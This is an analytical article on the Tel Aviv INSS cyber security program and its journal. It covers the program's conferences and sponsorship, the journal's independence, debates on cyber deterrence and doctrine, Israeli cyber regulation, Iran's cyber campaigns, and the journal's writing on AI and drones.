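# The INSS Cyber Program and Its Journal Cyber, Intelligence, and Security

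## The program, its journals and its conferences

The Institute for National Security Studies (INSS) is a think tank in Tel Aviv that studies Israel's national security and Middle Eastern affairs. It is separate from the American institute with the same initials at the National Defense University in Washington. Through the 2010s INSS ran a research program on cyberspace and how cyberattacks affect a state's security. Gabi Siboni, a reserve colonel and engineer, headed the program. It first published its work in the journal *Military and Strategic Affairs* and then, from January 2017, in its own journal, *Cyber, Intelligence, and Security*. The program also held a conference, which moved from Tel Aviv to Washington in 2015.

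INSS is a public benefit company and an external institute of Tel Aviv University. *Cyber Security Summit* (2016), INSS's printed program for one of those conferences, describes the institute as non-partisan and independent. It also acknowledges close ties to the country's political leadership and armed forces, where many of its staff had held senior posts. Amos Yadlin, chief of military intelligence from 2006 to 2010, became the institute's director in November 2011 and was also the journal's editor in chief.

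### The cyber program

INSS first called the program Cyber Warfare and later Cyber Security. Siboni set out its aims in June 2013, in the introduction to *Cyberspace and National Security*, an INSS book of reprinted articles. The program's researchers were to create a common language for discussing cyberspace and national security, develop and examine national policy, and find guidelines for an Israeli doctrine of cyber warfare. *INSS*, on i-HLS, a homeland-security news site that carried the program's work, gives the last aim more narrowly as a "defense doctrine". Offense still stayed on the program's agenda, and Siboni was inviting articles on it as late as 2017.

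Tabansky explained the aim of a common language in *Basic Concepts in Cyber Warfare*. The subject was new and demanded technical knowledge, and the mass media covering it were competing for an audience, so confusion was likely. He wrote that Israel lacked a public discussion of cyber security, and he therefore proposed working definitions that people could use when they argued about Israel's defense.

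The Joseph and Jeanette Neubauer Foundation of Philadelphia supported the program, and Lior Tabansky's title, Neubauer research associate, came from its name. Siboni acknowledged the foundation in 2013 without giving a sum. The research topics he listed that year included the cyber capabilities of China and Iran, the spread of cyber weapons, the effect of cybercrime on national security, and a proposal for regulating cyber defense in the civilian sector. In 2012 INSS had also started a Cyber Policy and Strategy Forum, where technology companies met strategists and policymakers. Siboni complained that technical knowledge was growing very fast while policymakers' discussions remained separate from it.

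Siboni had commanded the reconnaissance unit of the Golani infantry brigade, and he held engineering degrees from Tel Aviv University and a doctorate in geographic information systems from Ben-Gurion University. He joined INSS in 2005. *Prof. Gabi Siboni*, a biography from a later employer, ICGS, lists him as head of both the Military and Strategic Affairs program and the cyber program from 2006 to 2020, with no separate starting date for the second. While at INSS, he consulted for the security establishment. According to *Gabi Siboni keynote speaker*, from the speakers' bureau gspeakers, from 2005 to 2021 he was also deputy and chief methodologist of an Israel Defense Forces (IDF) research center on the use and buildup of forces. If those dates are right, he worked for the army throughout the years he ran a program meant to inform its doctrine.

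Hadas Klein coordinated both of Siboni's programs and managed the forum. She was also the journal's coordinator in 2017, and INSS gave her address to companies that wanted to sponsor the 2014 conference.

### From *Military and Strategic Affairs* to *Cyber, Intelligence, and Security*

*Military and Strategic Affairs*, which Siboni founded and edited, covered far more than cyberspace. The INSS program of the same name dealt with force development and operations, the ethics and law of war, relations between soldiers and civilians, and military technology. From 2013 to 2015, INSS collected eight of the journal's cyber articles each year in a book to accompany its conference. The 2014 book included two articles on Stuxnet, the malware that sabotaged Iranian uranium centrifuges. The 2015 book covered subjects ranging from the Islamic State's online strategy to commercial espionage in Israel.

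INSS launched *Cyber, Intelligence, and Security* in January 2017. In his foreword to the first issue, Siboni called it "a direct continuation" of the older journal, which INSS had published for eight years, but its scope was narrower. It still covered doctrine, training, command and the other parts of building an army, but now as parts of "cyber-force construction". Articles on civil-military relations or ground operations no longer had an obvious place in it.

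Siboni opened the journal to civilian matters, asking for work on regulation, privacy, national resilience, information sharing, partnerships between government and business, and states' relations with the giant technology companies. He also wanted readers and writers from industry, including both developers of security products and their customers. Intelligence, new in the title, got little space in the foreword, but two of the first issue's seven articles were about how intelligence agencies work. Artificial intelligence was absent from both the foreword and the fourteen topics in INSS's *Call for Papers and Citing Instructions*, but the first issue carried an article on AI in cybersecurity by Nadine Wirkuttis and Klein.

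Siboni applied the new scope loosely. The October 2019 issue of INSS's *Cyber, Intelligence, and Security* (2019) opened with an article on the arms race in space, and a later issue included one on Chinese investments in Sri Lanka.

INSS published the journal in English and Hebrew and put the full text on its website. Submissions could be up to 6,000 words, including notes. INSS described the journal as refereed in every masthead and as peer reviewed in the call for papers, but in neither place did it give the number of referees or state whether authors and referees knew each other's names. In 2017 the advisory board had nineteen members, all at institutions outside Israel, in fifteen countries. Five worked in the United States. The others included Myriam Dunn Cavelty of the Swiss Federal Institute of Technology in Zurich and T.V. Paul of McGill University in Montreal. By October 2019 the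 board had a twentieth member, Kobi Michael, who was on the INSS staff.

The journal began with a schedule of three issues a year and kept to it in 2017, when the December issue, INSS's *Cyber, Intelligence, and Security* (2017), was the third. It seems to have fallen behind by October 2019, when the masthead still listed three issues a year but the issue was only the second of its volume. The institute changed the stated frequency to two issues a year in the March 2020 issue, INSS's *Cyber, Intelligence, and Security* (2020).

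### The conferences

INSS was holding an annual international conference on cyberspace by September 2012, when the Israeli news outlet Arutz Sheva (2012) reported on one. Michael Hayden, a former CIA director, spoke there alongside Yadlin, and the sessions covered cybercrime, terrorism and the protection of industrial control systems. Rami Efrati of the National Cyber Bureau, part of the prime minister's office, told the reporter that cyber warfare was a real threat. Efrati returned as a speaker four years later, by then president of a cyber security company.

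For its conference in Tel Aviv on April 8 and 9, 2014, the institute partnered with the Cyber Security Forum Initiative (CSFI), an American association of cyber professionals. The conference was now called Defensive Cyberspace Operations and Intelligence (DCOI). The advance notice, InfoSec News' *Attend The DCOI* (2014), listed as Israeli partners four government or army bodies (the National Cyber Bureau, the Ministry of Intelligence, the chief scientist's office and the army's computing and communications corps) and the Israel Export Institute. The speakers were to include the minister of intelligence, Yuval Steinitz, the outgoing head of Unit 8200 (Israel's signals-intelligence unit), and the commanders of the Brazilian army's cyber center and of Spain's joint cyber command.

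Trade was part of the plan from early on. In *Cyberspace and National Security Selected Articles II*, the INSS book for that year's meeting, Siboni listed objectives that included closer work between Israeli and American agencies and more exposure for the Israeli cyber market among American companies.

Al-Monitor (2014) reported in December that Siboni would chair the institute's first major conference in Washington. It took place on April 27 and 28, 2015, with one day at the Ronald Reagan Building and one at George Washington University. INSS's press release, *First Israel-US Defensive Cyberspace Operations & Intelligence Conference to be Held* (PR Newswire, 2015), announced former secretary of homeland security Michael Chertoff, a former chief technology officer of the CIA, and more than twenty-five Israeli companies with products to show. In the accompanying volume, again titled *Cyberspace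 and National Security*, Siboni justified the move to the United States on the ground that cyberspace has no borders.

In *Cyber*, an i-HLS interview before the event, he was blunter. He said that American firms buying security tend to trust other American firms, and that he wanted to help Israeli companies overcome this and win business, including federal contracts. He said the conference would build trust by letting the two sides get to know each other.

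By INSS's count more than 500 people came in 2015, 70 percent of them from business. The organizers had arranged 400 meetings between companies in advance. These figures come from a brochure for prospective sponsors of the next conference, INSS's *Defensive Cyberspace Operations & Intelligence Conference* (2016), in which creating business opportunities stands first among four objectives, ahead of knowledge and public debate. The brochure has a price list:

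| Package | Price | Main speaking role or benefit |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Diamond | $35,000 | Moderating a 45-minute panel, plus a 15-minute presentation |
| Platinum | $25,000 | A place on a panel, plus a 10-minute presentation |
| Gold | $15,000 | A 10-minute presentation and an exhibit |
| Silver | $10,000 | A 10-minute presentation |
| Bronze | $8,000 | An exhibit only |

INSS was selling places on its panels, including the chair's seat. It also told sponsors that the Israeli government was paying for Israeli companies to come and present. The printed program called the 2016 event "a concerted effort of the state of Israel" and INSS.

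The 2016 conference took place at George Washington University on May 18 and 19, with Check Point, an Israeli firewall maker, as its platinum sponsor. According to The CyberWire's *US-Israel cyber cooperation* (2016), Check Point's founder gave a talk, and its head of government business moderated the panel on advanced cyber defense. The panel included an American assistant secretary of homeland security and a scientist from Israel Aerospace Industries (IAI), a state-owned arms maker that also sponsored the conference. Neither the program nor The CyberWire gives the sum Check Point paid, so it is unclear whether the sponsorship included the moderator's role.

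The event was partly a trade fair, but speakers also debated cyber threats and policy. Siboni opened it by interviewing David Petraeus, the former CIA director, who said the Islamic State had dangerous cyber capabilities. Siboni asked whether the group could carry out a serious cyberattack. When Petraeus cited Iranian and Syrian attacks, Siboni pointed out that the Islamic State was not behind them. Richard Clarke, a former White House adviser, argued that treaties could limit cyber war as they had limited nuclear arms. Several later speakers doubted this because criminal gangs can get hold of the equivalent of strategic weapons. Irwin (2016), in *Industry Experts Discuss Global Cyber Security Efforts, Concerns*, reported that Frank Cilluffo, who ran a security center at the university, thought American banks were far ahead of retailers and water utilities in sharing information about attacks.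 Cilluffo also sat on the journal's advisory board.

INSS numbered these meetings inconsistently, calling the 2015 conference the fifth annual one and the 2016 conference the third. Both numbers can be right if the first is counted from the institute's earlier conferences on cyberspace and the second from the 2014 meeting with CSFI. No DCOI conference after 2016 has been found.

### The last issue

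The latest known issue of *Cyber, Intelligence, and Security* is Volume 4, No. 1, from March 2020. No closure notice has been found. According to that issue's masthead, the journal was to appear twice a year, which suggests that INSS still planned to continue it at the time.

In January 2020 INSS relaunched *Strategic Assessment*, the general journal it had started in 1998, in a larger format. In a note to the first relaunched issue (INSS, *Strategic Assessment*, 2020), the new editors, Kobi Michael and Omer Einav, described three changes: double-blind review, in which neither author nor referee knows who the other is; online-first publication; and new sections for policy papers, literature surveys and interviews. They wanted the journal to cover national security "in the broadest sense of the term", which would include much of what the cyber journal published. The issue included a survey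 of writing on AI and policy. The editors did not mention the cyber journal, although Michael was on its advisory board. The two journals ran side by side for at least two months.

Siboni also left INSS in 2020, after fourteen years at the head of his programs, and became a senior research fellow at the Jerusalem Institute for Strategy and Security. No known source states that the journal ended because it lost its editor or that *Strategic Assessment* absorbed it, and none gives any other reason for its end.

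The INSS website is of little help in establishing the journal's status. In 2026 its menu of publications listed *Strategic Assessment* but not the cyber journal, while the page for the first issue, INSS's *Cyber, Intelligence, and Security*, was still online. INSS's staff page *Gabi Siboni* still presented him in August 2026 as the head of both programs, six years after he had left. Given that outdated page, INSS may well have stopped the journal without announcing it.

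### The journal's independence and reliability

Siboni edited the journal, ran the program that published it, and wrote for it. He co-wrote one article in each of the issues of January 2017, October 2019 and March 2020, which contain twenty-two articles in total. Klein co-wrote the 2019 article with him, and his co-authors in 2020 included Gal Sapir, by then one of the journal's coordinators. Including Klein's 2017 article on AI, the people who produced the journal wrote or co-wrote four of the twenty-two articles. The mastheads do not show who chose the referees for the articles Siboni co-wrote.

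Some contributors also had commercial ties to the subjects they wrote about. Siboni's October 2019 article dealt with managing cyber risk in supply chains, and he worked as a consultant on risk management, among other fields. David Tayouri, whose article on detecting covert influence campaigns on social media opened the March 2020 issue, was a deputy director of engineering at ELTA Systems, part of IAI. In the 2016 conference program, IAI had advertised a system that combined cyber intelligence, cyber defense and information warfare. To its credit, the journal printed Tayouri's job title on the first page of his article. Yigal Unna also wrote for the journal while heading Israel's national cyber directorate, so he was hardly a neutral judge of the policy he carried out.

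The refereeing, the foreign board and the outside authors weigh against this. The refereeing is some evidence, but it would be stronger if INSS had described it as fully as it did for *Strategic Assessment*. The board is weaker evidence than it looks, because readers can't tell from a list of advisers how often the editor consulted them. The outside authors are the best argument for the journal. For example, Zeev Shapira, an independent researcher, and Gil Baram, of a research workshop at Tel Aviv University, wrote the article on the space arms race. They criticized earlier writing for looking at space almost entirely from the American side, and they gave a source for nearly every event they described.

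There is no sign that a sponsor or a ministry ever altered an article. A more likely weakness is that the editor, authors and officials had mostly built their careers in the same institutions and shared the same assumptions. The journal is therefore good evidence of what people close to Israel's security establishment believed in a given year. When its authors praise Israeli cyber policy or predict that a technology will work, their claims need checking against independent sources.

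## Cyberspace as a national security problem

Tabansky set out the program's basic definitions in *Basic Concepts in Cyber Warfare* in May 2011. He defined cyberspace as connected networks of information technology, together with the data they hold and carry. The definition covers the internet, telecommunication networks, single-purpose networks, and the computers inside other machines. It is broader than everyday usage because it can include networks that can't be reached through the internet.

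Tabansky described cyberspace in three layers. The bottom layer is physical and consists of cables, processors, transmitters and the electricity that runs them. The middle layer is the software that controls the hardware, and the top layer is the data. People built all of this, and private organizations run much of it without regard to national borders. Tabansky noted that properties such as decentralization reflect how networks happened to grow and need not be permanent. His conclusions about attack and defense therefore apply to the cyberspace of 2011 and may not hold later.

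### Attack, defense and deterrence

Tabansky defines a cyberattack as an attack that uses software or hardware as its weapon. Stuxnet qualifies because malware broke the centrifuges, while bombing a data center does not. The victim of a cyberattack knows much less about what happened than the victim of an air raid. Faults and intrusions often have the same symptoms. Even a victim who finds an intruder can rarely tell who it is, or what they want, since the same access can be used for spying, theft or sabotage.

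Tabansky described defense as detecting unauthorized access, tracing it, stopping the damage from spreading and restoring the systems. The defender has to cover every route and keep paying for updates, while the attacker's tools are cheap. It is also unclear who is responsible for defense. An army can guard a closed network it controls, but security forces send most of their communications over commercial infrastructure. Tabansky concluded that attack had a clear advantage.

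He ranked hostile acts in cyberspace by severity, with physical damage to civilian targets at the top and propaganda and website defacement at the bottom. To decide whether an attack was part of a war, he asked whether a state was behind it, whether it caused or could have caused damage and casualties, and whether it needed resources that mainly states have. He admitted that these questions were very hard to answer well enough to base policy on. His low ranking of propaganda was outdated by March 2020, when Tayouri wrote in INSS's journal that influence operations had become a major concern worldwide, citing the 2016 American election.

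Nuclear deterrence relies on the threat of retaliation, which requires a state to know that it has been attacked and by whom. In cyberspace, a state can't be certain that it has been attacked or quickly identify the attacker, so Tabansky called the Cold War model "utterly impracticable" there. The remaining option is deterrence by denial, which means making attacks fail so that an attacker expects to gain nothing.

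Other authors the program published saw more use in deterrence. "A Blueprint for Cyber Deterrence," by Cilluffo and two co-authors, appeared in the program's conference volume with a subtitle about building stability through strength (INSS, 2014). In 2017 Siboni himself, with Matthew Cohen and Chuck Freilich, made deterrence one of the four main parts of a model for cyber defense. Tabansky's premise is also open to a factual objection. Writing in the journal that year, David Sternberg, a Harvard Kennedy School graduate, noted research that treats attribution as a matter of degree. Investigators combine digital traces with other intelligence and rarely fail when the target is valuable enough.

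A case from Siboni's later study of Iran supports both sides. Attackers began flooding American banks' websites with traffic in 2012, and the United States charged seven Iranians in 2016. Attribution was possible, but public charges took about four years, too long to support a threat of immediate retaliation. Some American strategists reject deterrence on other grounds. The Cipher Brief, a security news site, published an argument based on Richard Harknett's work, which treats cyberspace as an environment of constant offense. On this view, a state has to keep seizing the initiative because there is no period of calm for deterrence to preserve.

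### Is cyber a separate field of war?

In *Cyber Warfare*, Even and Siman-Tov (2012) called cyberspace a new domain of warfare alongside land, sea, air and space. They described a cyber arms race and urged the Israeli government to prepare faster, although it had set up a National Cyber Staff that January. In *Developing a Doctrine for Cyberwarfare in the Conventional Campaign*, Tira (2018) wrote more cautiously that cyber was evolving into another branch of state warfare. He also noted that cyberwarfare depends on intelligence about a specific opponent in a particular context. That makes it an unusual branch, because code written for one opponent's network may be useless against another's, while an army can use the same tanks against different enemies. Tira had a commercial interest in the subject, as co-founder of a company that builds cyber capabilities.

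Simchoni (2017), in *Campaign in Cyber or Cyber in the Campaign*, took the opposite view. He accepted that cyber was vital to Israel and growing, but denied that it was a distinct, independent field. He argued mainly from history that security and intelligence campaigns have succeeded when commanders fitted new fields into their existing means, methods and concepts. He thought this mattered most when leaders have to assess a situation and use force on several fronts at once. A separate cyber campaign would presumably split decisions that they need to make together.

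Alessandro Guarino and Emilio Iasiello raised a different objection in the June 2017 issue of INSS's journal. They noted that not all scholars accepted NATO's decision to declare cyberspace a domain of war. They wrote that cyberspace is wholly artificial and that every part of it falls under some form of sovereignty. Servers are on a state's territory, and treaties cover even the cables on the seabed. This weakens the comparison with the high seas or outer space, but it doesn't prevent armies from fighting in cyberspace, since they also fight on sovereign land.

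Siman-Tov returned to the subject in 2018 with Noam Alon, in INSS's *The Cybersphere Obligates and Facilitates a Revolution in Intelligence Affairs*. They argued that intelligence agencies were making the same mistake as armies and world powers that had failed to see the potential of a new technology and lost their advantage. The agencies still used the intelligence cycle, a model from between the two world wars in which requests, collection, analysis and reporting follow one another in fixed stages. Siman-Tov and Alon wanted to change the whole system. They thought the agencies lacked urgency because they were still succeeding, especially in tactical and operational work.

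That explanation is also the best argument against them, because agencies' continued success with the old model may show that it still works. To show otherwise, Siman-Tov and Alon would need examples of strategic failures that a reformed agency would have avoided. Matteo Bonfanti's *Cyber Intelligence*, in the same issue, still used the old cycle to explain how analysts produce cyber intelligence, a term that he said had no settled definition.

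Simchoni and the two reformers disagree less than the titles of their papers suggest. Simchoni wrote about how leaders plan a campaign, while the reformers wrote about how agencies organize their work. An agency could rebuild itself and then supply ordinary campaigns better. They do disagree about how much of the old structure to keep. Both sides can cite historical examples, Simchoni of armies that absorbed a new technology and the reformers of armies that missed one, so these don't resolve the disagreement.

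Later writers were still divided. In the Texas National Security Review's *Cyber Conflict as an Intelligence Contest*, Michael Fischerkeller, Harknett and Warner argued that the scale of cyber activity makes it more than intelligence work. The other participants were unconvinced. Segell (2021) reported in *Consistency of Civil-Military Relations in the Israel Defense Forces* that the Israeli army ranked cyber threats equally with those from states, armed groups and nonconventional weapons. He also said that escalation in one area could spread to all the others, which supports Simchoni's view that leaders must plan for them together.

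### The comparison with rockets

In the June 2017 issue of INSS's journal, Sternberg compared cyberattacks with what he called terror ballistics, meaning the rockets, missiles, mortars and drones that armed groups fire at Israel. He began with a remark by Brigadier General Itai Brun, who recalled that the first rockets, in the 1980s, had not seemed a serious threat. Sternberg took his method from the political scientist Richard Neustadt and the historian Ernest May, who advised decision makers to list the differences in an analogy as well as the similarities.

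Rockets and malware are similar mostly in the position they give the attacker. Both are cheap and quick to launch, and both reach civilian targets deep inside a country. States can act through smaller groups and deny involvement. The defender may know broadly who the enemy is but not who fired a particular rocket, or from where, so retaliation can hit the wrong people. Attackers add to that risk when they launch from a residential street or through a stranger's hijacked computer. Both sides also learn from each round, which is why Sternberg preferred the comparison with rockets to one with disease.

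The comparison is weaker on the weapons themselves. Rockets must be launched from within a known range, and Israel knows its main enemies and their territory, whereas a cyberattack can come from anywhere and stay hidden for years. Cyber activity is also constant, while rocket fire mostly comes in rounds. Missile defense can be worth having even if some rockets get through, but a single undetected breach may bring down a whole computer system.

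Sternberg thought the similarities between rocket and cyber threats were strong enough if leaders used the analogy to think about learning and the growth of a threat, and ignored pace and scale. This is reasonable advice about attitude but much less useful as a guide to what Israel should do. By his own account, the two measures that worked best against rockets were seizing arms shipments and the Iron Dome interceptor system. Neither applies well to cyber, because cyberweapons need no shipments and one leak can defeat the defense. He accepted this and recommended a mix of cyber strategies, with none taking priority.

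His list of strategies, the "six Ds", is also confused. The abstract lists defense, detection, deterrence, defeat, deny and diplomacy. The body of the article omits detection and deterrence, adds "diminish", and uses both "deny" and "denial".

Two of his other claims don't hold up. He wrote that a cyberweapon works only once, because defenders can block it once they identify it. Yet the Shamoon malware, which damaged the computers of the Saudi oil company Aramco in 2012, returned in new versions in 2016 and 2018. Its return fits better with his observation that published code becomes raw material for new weapons. He also answered skeptics such as Thomas Rid and Martin Libicki, who think the danger of cyberwar is exaggerated, by noting that most Israelis now saw their heavy spending on missile defense as a success. This shows that rockets were worth defending against, but it doesn't answer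 the skeptics' doubts about cyberwar.

### Regulating Israeli cyberspace

Siboni and Ido Sivan-Sevilla, a research fellow in the program, wrote about the civilian side in the first issue of INSS's cyber journal. They treated the state as society's risk manager, an idea from the economist David Moss. A state can reduce a risk by preventing or limiting harm, or redistribute it, for example through insurance or by changing who is liable. They found that Israel managed cyber risk almost entirely by trying to prevent attacks.

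A 1998 law required bodies that the state considered critical to protect their information systems, and from 2002 an authority inside the Shin Bet, the domestic security service, supervised them. These bodies included the electric company, the railways, the oil refineries and the airline El Al. Government units also guided finance, energy and health care. Most other companies decided for themselves how much protection to buy, and Siboni and Sivan-Sevilla wanted the state to fill this gap. Ordinary companies account for most activity in cyberspace and supply government ministries, and startups with little money for security sometimes write products that sensitive bodies use. An attacker can get into better-guarded systems through these companies.

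They compared Israel's model with two others. The United States relied mostly on market forces and voluntary standards, although 47 states had data breach notification laws. The European Union preferred binding rules, including a uniform notification duty from May 2018. Israel regulated critical bodies strictly but left other companies to the market, with no general duty to tell customers about a breach.

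Siboni and Sivan-Sevilla suggested using business licensing or an official security seal to give companies a reason to protect themselves. They wanted rules to vary with a company's exposure and the damage a breach could do, so that an insurer would not face the same demands as a drug maker. Companies in every sector would have to report breaches to a national response team and share information with the public. They argued that a company will spend more on preventing breaches if it knows it must report them and pay for the damage.

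Siboni and Sivan-Sevilla openly acknowledged that companies expect to pay a lot for little benefit, and that a slow regulator may lock them into standards that no longer match the threats. But they didn't estimate the cost of compliance or work out how a startup with few resources would meet it. They also described how the state had moved to extend its export controls on cyber products, then stopped when the industry complained that it would lose business to competitors in unsupervised countries. They presented this as a sign of mutual understanding between industry and the Defense Ministry, but it could equally be an example of a theory they had summarized a few pages earlier, in which regulation serves well-organized private interests.

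The loss of privacy comes mainly from information sharing. A 2015 American law limited the liability of companies that share threat information with the government. The authors acknowledged that such sharing encourages companies to collect more data and give it to the state, and they doubted that the European Union would accept it. Even so, they suggested that Israel consider the American approach and proposed no particular safeguard. This is a serious omission, because they had also observed that armies and intelligence agencies mostly regulate themselves, and that Israel had not updated the data-protection parts of its 1981 privacy law.

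### The study of Iran

Siboni, Léa Abramski and Gal Sapir applied the program's ideas to one adversary, Iran, in the March 2020 issue of INSS's journal. They traced Iran's interest in cyberspace to the protests of 2009, which Iranians organized partly on social media, and the discovery of Stuxnet in 2010. They inferred Iran's strategy from incidents they collected from security companies, the press and official statements, and had no technical evidence of their own.

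| Campaign | Main targets | Basis for blaming Iran |
|---|---|---|
| Operation Ababil, from 2012 | Websites of American banks | A group with alleged government links claimed it; American charges against seven Iranians |
| Shamoon, 2012, 2016 and 2018 | Aramco, then Saudi ministries and the region's energy companies | Reports by security companies and a think tank |
| Rocket Kitten, exposed in 2014 | Israeli scientists, NATO officials, Iranian dissidents | A report by Check Point |
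| OilRig, 2016 | About 120 Israeli organizations | A report by ClearSky |
| Wilted Tulip, exposed in 2017 | Israeli government agencies, foreign companies | ClearSky and Trend Micro; false websites made with an Iranian tool |
| Phosphorus, 2019 | 241 email accounts, after more than 2,700 attempts to identify targets' accounts | Microsoft |

The case against Iran is strongest for the attacks on the banks, where the American charges added to a public claim of responsibility. For most of the other attacks, readers have to trust the security companies, which have the technical data but also sell protection. One of them, Check Point, had sponsored the program's 2016 conference. An Iranian website tool is weak evidence on its own, since anyone might use one to mislead investigators. The choice of targets strengthens the case, because few other states would want to spy on all of Israeli officials,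 Saudi royals and Iranian dissidents. But it points to Iranian interests and doesn't show that the government gave the orders. Siboni and his co-authors often kept this distinction when they described an incident, using words such as "allegedly", but dropped it when they discussed the strategy.

They also made mistakes that a referee should have caught. They dated the Madi spying campaign to 2018 on one page and 2012 on another, though their source was a Kaspersky report from July 2012. They wrote that the State Department and the Treasury had indicted people, which neither department does. Their worst error was to cite Iran's denial of the September 2019 attack on Aramco as an example of how easily it denies cyber operations, when that attack was a drone and missile strike.

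They drew four patterns from the incidents. The best known is tit for tat, in which Iran times its attacks to answer sanctions and other pressure. Less than a day after President Trump announced in May 2018 that he was leaving the nuclear agreement, Iranian hackers began sending deceptive emails to American allies. The authors inferred that Iran had prepared the campaign and held it back for the occasion. They also wrote that attacks became fewer and smaller after the agreement, but gave no count. Their own list includes attacks on Israel and Saudi Arabia in 2016 and 2017, and one on an American security contractor in May 2017, all while the agreement was in force. They also claimed that Russia and China do not especially shape their cyber strategies around geopolitical events, though Sternberg had already mentioned cyberattacks in Russia's conflicts with Estonia and Georgia.

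Another pattern is economic resilience, and the evidence for it includes stolen engineering software, university courses and a state innovation fund of $225 million. The theft fits a plan to get around sanctions, but the courses and the fund look like ordinary industrial policy, and the authors gave little support for calling investment in education part of an offensive strategy. They also saw Iran exploiting deniability by working through hackers and allied groups whose ties to the state are unclear. This is plausible but difficult to test, since we would expect a government to deny involvement whether or not it was guilty.

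The remaining pattern, the defense of the regime's values, is the best supported because much of it happened in public. Iran shut down the internet across the country for almost a week in November 2019, and in 2016 an Iranian prosecutor said the country was banning 14,000 websites and accounts a week. Even here the paper goes too far. When the commander of the Basij militia announced a thousand "cyber battalions", it multiplied that number by 500, the size of an ordinary battalion, and concluded that the regime had probably launched more than half a million accounts.

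## Artificial intelligence in the journal

INSS researchers and the journal's outside authors wrote about artificial intelligence (AI) as a means of running unmanned machines, a tool for defending networks, a target for attackers, and an instrument of political influence. The work on unmanned machines came first and began outside the cyber program.

### Unmanned and autonomous machines

INSS set up a technology forecasting program in 2012. Its researchers chose unmanned military systems as a trial subject and tried to work out how armies would use them in 2033 and what Israel should do about it. INSS published the study in Hebrew in December 2014 as Memorandum 145. Yoav Zacks and Liran Antebi, an INSS researcher, edited it. *Who Will Stop the Robots?* (Antebi, 2013) had already discussed unmanned systems in *Military and Strategic Affairs*.

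An English summary in *Technology Forecasting and Policy Implications* (Zacks and Antebi, 2014) gives three forecasts for 2033. Autonomous systems would be able to plan almost any tactical military task, unmanned systems would be able to carry out almost any of these tasks, and unmanned systems would usually work in groups, some of them as swarms. About twenty-five professionals from different fields then discussed policy through an online system, where they asked and answered questions and rated the answers. They used Imen-Delphi, a method meant for designing a desirable future rather than predicting one.

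The group's twenty highest-rated proposals became the study's direct recommendations. Under these recommendations, Israel would expand unmanned intelligence gathering, prepare for enemies' drones, and fund its own drones by cutting the budgets of manned forces, while keeping a manned core. It would also help write treaties restricting unmanned systems, partly to protect its security and economic interests.

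Zacks and Antebi added more general recommendations of their own. They expected AI to make autonomous operation possible in many areas before the law allowed machines much freedom to decide. They therefore wanted Israel to work with other countries on the legal and ethical questions, and meanwhile to develop uncontroversial uses such as intelligence and logistics. Intelligence is a less safe place to start than they suggested, because a system that identifies targets influences the decision to attack them.

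The editors admitted that the study was small and short. They also assumed from the start that Israel's use of unmanned systems would grow sharply, whether or not the government prepared for it, so the group's enthusiasm is weak evidence that it should grow. The summary gives no probabilities for the forecasts.

The forecasts cover another seven years. Ynetnews' *Bots over boots*, a report on Israeli military robots, describes one operator controlling several machines as the next stage, which suggests that robots did not yet usually work in groups. Hamas's surprise attack on October 7, 2023, counts against a more speculative idea from Zacks and Antebi, that constant surveillance and fast analysis could make tactical surprise harder to achieve. Israel had invested heavily in both.

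Antebi returned to the subject in the December 2017 issue of INSS's journal, with Gabriel Boulianne Gobeil, a law student at McGill University. They asked how an enemy could attack large military drones, such as the American Predator and Reaper, through their computers. These drones are remotely controlled, so the article is hardly about AI, although AI might later run such machines. They divided a drone system into the ground control center, the satellite link and the aircraft, and estimated who could mount each kind of attack.

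| Attack | Least capable likely attacker | Recorded case | Suggested defense |
|---|---|---|---|
| Watching the drone's video | An individual | Insurgents against Predators; American and British agencies against Israeli drones | Encrypt the link |
| Watching the video and interrupting service | An individual or terrorist group | None | Encrypt the link |
| Replacing the video with false images | A company | None | Encrypt the link |
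| Sending false GPS positions | A state | Iran's alleged capture of an American RQ-170 in 2011 | Cryptography; detection of distorted signals or of their direction |
| Infecting the control center | A state | A virus at Creech Air Force Base in 2011 | Isolate the network; restrict removable drives and phones |

In the simplest and best-documented attack, insurgents used a laptop and a $25.95 program to watch unencrypted video from Predator drones. The video showed them whom the Americans were watching and how, so they didn't need to control the aircraft.

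The rating for the control center is doubtful. Boulianne Gobeil and Antebi judged that only states could carry out this attack because it normally requires physical access to a guarded site. But in their only example, the virus is thought to have arrived on removable drives that the drone operators plugged in, and nobody has publicly shown that a state sent it.

They also confused GPS satellites with the communications satellites that carry the drone's video and commands, describing a single satellite that does both jobs. They wrote that GPS devices use a code to transmit to satellites, but GPS receivers only receive signals. The difference matters for defense because encrypting the video link does not stop someone from sending the GPS receiver false positions.

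They recommended assessing each system against its likely enemies, building in an alarm that reveals unauthorized access, and encrypting more of the links. They accepted that protection has drawbacks, since decryption takes time and extra equipment can make a stealth aircraft visible to radar.

They left out small drones, which at the time mostly needed a direct line of sight to the operator. That distinction is now less clear. According to IISS (2026), a London research institute, Ukraine has put Starlink satellite terminals on heavy multicopters, so battery life now limits their range. The links' vulnerability has also become a reason to use AI. Antebi told Ynetnews that heavy electronic interference in Ukraine was pushing armies toward autonomous tools. A drone that needs no operator has no control link to jam, but its software has to recognize the target correctly.

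### A tool of defense

Wirkuttis, a doctoral student in Okinawa and former intern in the cyber program, wrote the journal's first article on AI, *Artificial Intelligence in Cybersecurity*, with Klein in January 2017. In the abstract on INSS's website, they called cybersecurity arguably the field that could benefit most from AI.

They began their case with the faults of ordinary intrusion detection systems. Some of these systems look for patterns of activity that experts defined as malicious, and others look for departures from patterns defined as normal. If the experts define the patterns badly, the system misses attacks or blocks harmless traffic. These systems also handle large volumes of data poorly, and people have to keep adjusting them as the network changes.

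In their article in INSS's journal, Wirkuttis and Klein matched three AI techniques to the cyber kill chain, which divides an attack into seven phases. The attacker looks for weaknesses, prepares malicious code, delivers it, exploits a weakness, installs software, opens a channel for remote control and finally acts on the target. Wirkuttis and Klein aimed to stop the attacker before the exploit phase where possible.

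Wirkuttis and Klein proposed using software agents for early warning. Each agent watches its own part of a network, adapts to what it finds and exchanges information with the others. Together the agents can cover a whole network without a central monitor, which helps when an attack comes from many places. In one design, based on the human immune system, detection agents look for abnormal activity and alert a separate set of agents that counterattack. Wirkuttis and Klein noted that attackers had also used agents to find and exploit targets.

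Neural networks are programs that learn patterns from examples, and the authors wanted to use them to catch malicious code during delivery. In one experiment they reported, researchers trained a network on the headers of normal data packets, which carry information such as addresses. The system let through packets that fitted the learned pattern and rejected the rest. It stopped kinds of intrusion it had not been trained on and, by their account, produced no false alarms and missed no attacks. Such a result more likely means that the test was easy than that the detector is perfect.

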